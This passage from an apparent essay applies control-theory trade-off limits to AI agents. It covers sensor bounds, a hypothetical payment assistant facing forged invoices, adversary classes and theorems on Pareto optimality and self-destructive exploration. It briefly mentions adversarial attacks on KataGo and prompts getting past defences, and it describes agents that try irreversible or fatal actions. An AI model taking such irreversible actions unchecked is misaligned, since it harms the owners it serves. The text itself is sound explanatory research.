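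Pacelli and Theodorou tested the bound on a simple linear plant whose lowest possible cost is known. The bound was over half of that minimum at a sensor noise of about 2 and over 80% of it at about 10. Without control, this plant's state varies by only about 0.32, so at those noise levels the sensor provides very little information, and the lowest possible cost is already close to that of a fixed plan. They also simulated a car that follows a figure-eight track while its sensor reports position but not heading. At low noise, the bound was about 10% of the cost of a standard controller, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between the two. The uncorrected bound was negative there, so it gave no information.

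These theorems assume a fixed sensor. The office assistant, however, can subscribe to a credit-checking service, rent more computing power, collect more records or ask the owner a question, and these additions affect each theorem's limit differently. A new source of information helps against the sensor limit, but more computing power does not, because the proof already allows unlimited computation. In KataGo's games, both players already see the whole board, so there was no missing information to add, and search and training could still improve how the program used what it saw.

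One way to restore a fixed plant is to count every purchase and question as an action. The plant is then what the agent cannot change, such as prices, delivery times, the services on offer and the owner's working hours. A limit for this larger loop may be much weaker than a limit for any one sensor, because it must hold even with the best sensor the agent can get. It also goes out of date quickly, since a new service changes the plant.

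The assistant cannot create more of the owner's time, for example. Suppose fifty payment requests arrive each day, each equally likely to be genuine or forged, with nothing to tell them apart, and the owner can check twenty. Whatever rule the assistant uses for the other thirty, it gets fifteen wrong on average. Choosing which requests the owner sees does not change that average, so the expected number of errors is conserved among assistants that use all twenty checks.

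Even so, the assistant can reduce the damage by sending the owner the largest invoices to check. The errors disappear if the owner has time to check all fifty, or if suppliers start using electronic signatures that forgers cannot copy. An assistant that can ask a supplier for signed invoices can change its own plant in the middle of a task, whereas an engineer may redesign an aircraft once in a decade.

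### Disturbance

An adversary who adapts can still belong to a fixed class of disturbances. The class must be defined by what the adversary can see and change and what resources it has. It then includes every strategy within those limits. For the office assistant, it might include any email from anyone, but no changes to the company's register of approvals. The attacker may study the assistant for months and write a different email each time without leaving the class.

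The attacker's own limits can also help the defender. Majumdar and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying their sensor theorem to an adversary who watches a robot and tries to predict its next move. A proof that no adversary can predict the robot well from its past actions would guarantee the robot's safety against all of them, much as cryptography has long relied on hard problems for security. Majumdar and colleagues have not proved such a guarantee.

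Nobody knows which environments an open-ended agent will meet, so one might include every possible environment in the class. Two theorems show the consequences of doing so.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is normally a modest requirement that rules out clearly bad policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always choosing rock fails it when policies are scored on gain against the model and on exploitability. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that all policies are Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes every one a computer program could describe.

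The proof starts by assuming that, for an arbitrary policy A, some policy B does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since their results differ, there must be some sequence of events after which they act differently. One can construct an environment that reproduces those events, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent acts as A does and nothing otherwise. A beats B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if A is an assistant that deletes every email unread and B reads the first one, the environment would give the maximum reward forever for deleting that email and nothing for reading it.

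The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a finite total weight on future rewards. The 2015 version covers deterministic policies and a class somewhat larger than the computable environments, though its proof uses only a computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to random policies and to any class that contains the computable environments. The environment in the proof needs only finitely many states, so much smaller classes have the same problem.

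The theorem shows only that the test "never worse anywhere" cannot separate a useful assistant from a useless one in so wide a class of environments. It does not imply that all policies are equally good, or that a gain in one environment causes a loss in another. Policies can also be compared by their weighted average performance across environments, but Leike and Hutter show that the result can depend entirely on the weights. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there are weights that bring its average as close as one likes to the best possible. These weights are positive for every environment in the class, but nearly all of the weight goes to environments that punish any other behaviour. No-free-lunch theorems such as Schaffer's have a related weakness, because they weight all problems equally.

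The other theorem concerns learning. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for such an agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

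The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning no way to obtain close to the maximum reward forever. It does not assume that the world contains traps. If destruction was never possible, it is inaccessible from the start and the theorem is harmless. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. An advanced agent in the real world, though, would have to lose most of its abilities to lose every means of self-destruction.

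The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it stopped trying some risky plan after the tenth attempt. There is a computable environment that matches the real one up to that point, but in which the eleventh attempt would bring maximum rewards forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it would miss that reward in the second one and would not be optimal in every environment. It must therefore keep trying every plan for as long as the situation in which the plan could start keeps recurring. If one such plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

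*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs a theoretical agent of this kind, Inq, which looks only a bounded distance ahead. Cohen and colleagues also prove a weaker version of their theorem for agents that have to do well only on average over time.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 at first and may or may not start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay, and at the start it thinks the second action has an even chance of ever giving 1. One early test raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a test at step 100 gives 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, and another test would lower the expected value to at most 0.46.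 The agent sensibly stops testing, so it never finds out if the action starts to give 1 at step 101.

Another way out is to have someone else explore. Their own agent, Mentee, leaves risky experiments to a mentor, who may be a person, and asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead and that its initial list of possible mentors includes the real one. This guarantee is weaker than matching the best possible policy. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but must not do the dangerous things that the designer wants to avoid.

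A class can also be too narrow. Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption removes the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, but it leaves out the environments where safety matters most. For the office assistant, a useful class would lie between the two. It could allow any email and any price change, and list the irreversible actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting the accounts.

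### How informal waterbed talk goes wrong

People often mistake the performance of the best current systems for a limit. In 2018, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, but later robust classifiers improved on both its clean and its robust accuracy. Calling such a loss a limit requires a proof that no classifier can do better on a specified set of images.

Two failures aren't necessarily connected because one appeared after the other went away, though people often conclude that they are. After their first attack on KataGo, Wang and colleagues gave the program a hard-coded rule against passing too early, then trained a new attack that won by capturing large rings. The ring weakness was probably there all along, and they trained the new attack only because the easier one had stopped working. The later ring attacks of Tseng and colleagues also beat older versions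 of the program.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes five limitations of language models that persist as the models grow, including hallucination (the invention of false statements) and fragile retrieval of information. It argues that they follow from the theory of computation, finite information and limited samples. Even if all five arguments are right, they would establish only five separate limits. Showing a waterbed effect would require a further proof that less hallucination means worse retrieval, or the reverse.

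Some claims leave out a resource that would lower the total. A bound on the errors of an agent that judges refund requests only by the sender's style is of little use for an agent that can also look up approvals in the company's register. Control theorists calculate a new limit when such a resource is available. Fang and Zhu list earlier work that derives integrals like Bode's for loops whose controllers receive extra information from outside, including late reports about the disturbance.

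Bhatt and colleagues' theorem and Vassilev's argument are existence proofs, so they do not estimate how often a bad prompt will get past a defence. Likewise, "with probability 1" in Cohen and colleagues' theorem refers to an infinite future. If an agent tries a fatal plan once a day and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, it has an even chance of surviving for about 1,900 years. With a hundred attempts a day, that falls to about 19 years. The theorem covers both cases and does not establish which is more realistic.

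The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real bound because many supposed ones have turned out to be false. Several teams searched for a controller that would give the X-29 the required stability margin, although a short calculation with Bode's integral suggested that no linear controller could do so with the available bandwidth. A company could make a similar mistake by buying a more capable model each time its payment assistant fails. If some forged requests are identical to genuine ones, a better model will make as many errors on them as the old one, and the money would be better spent on a way to verify the sender.
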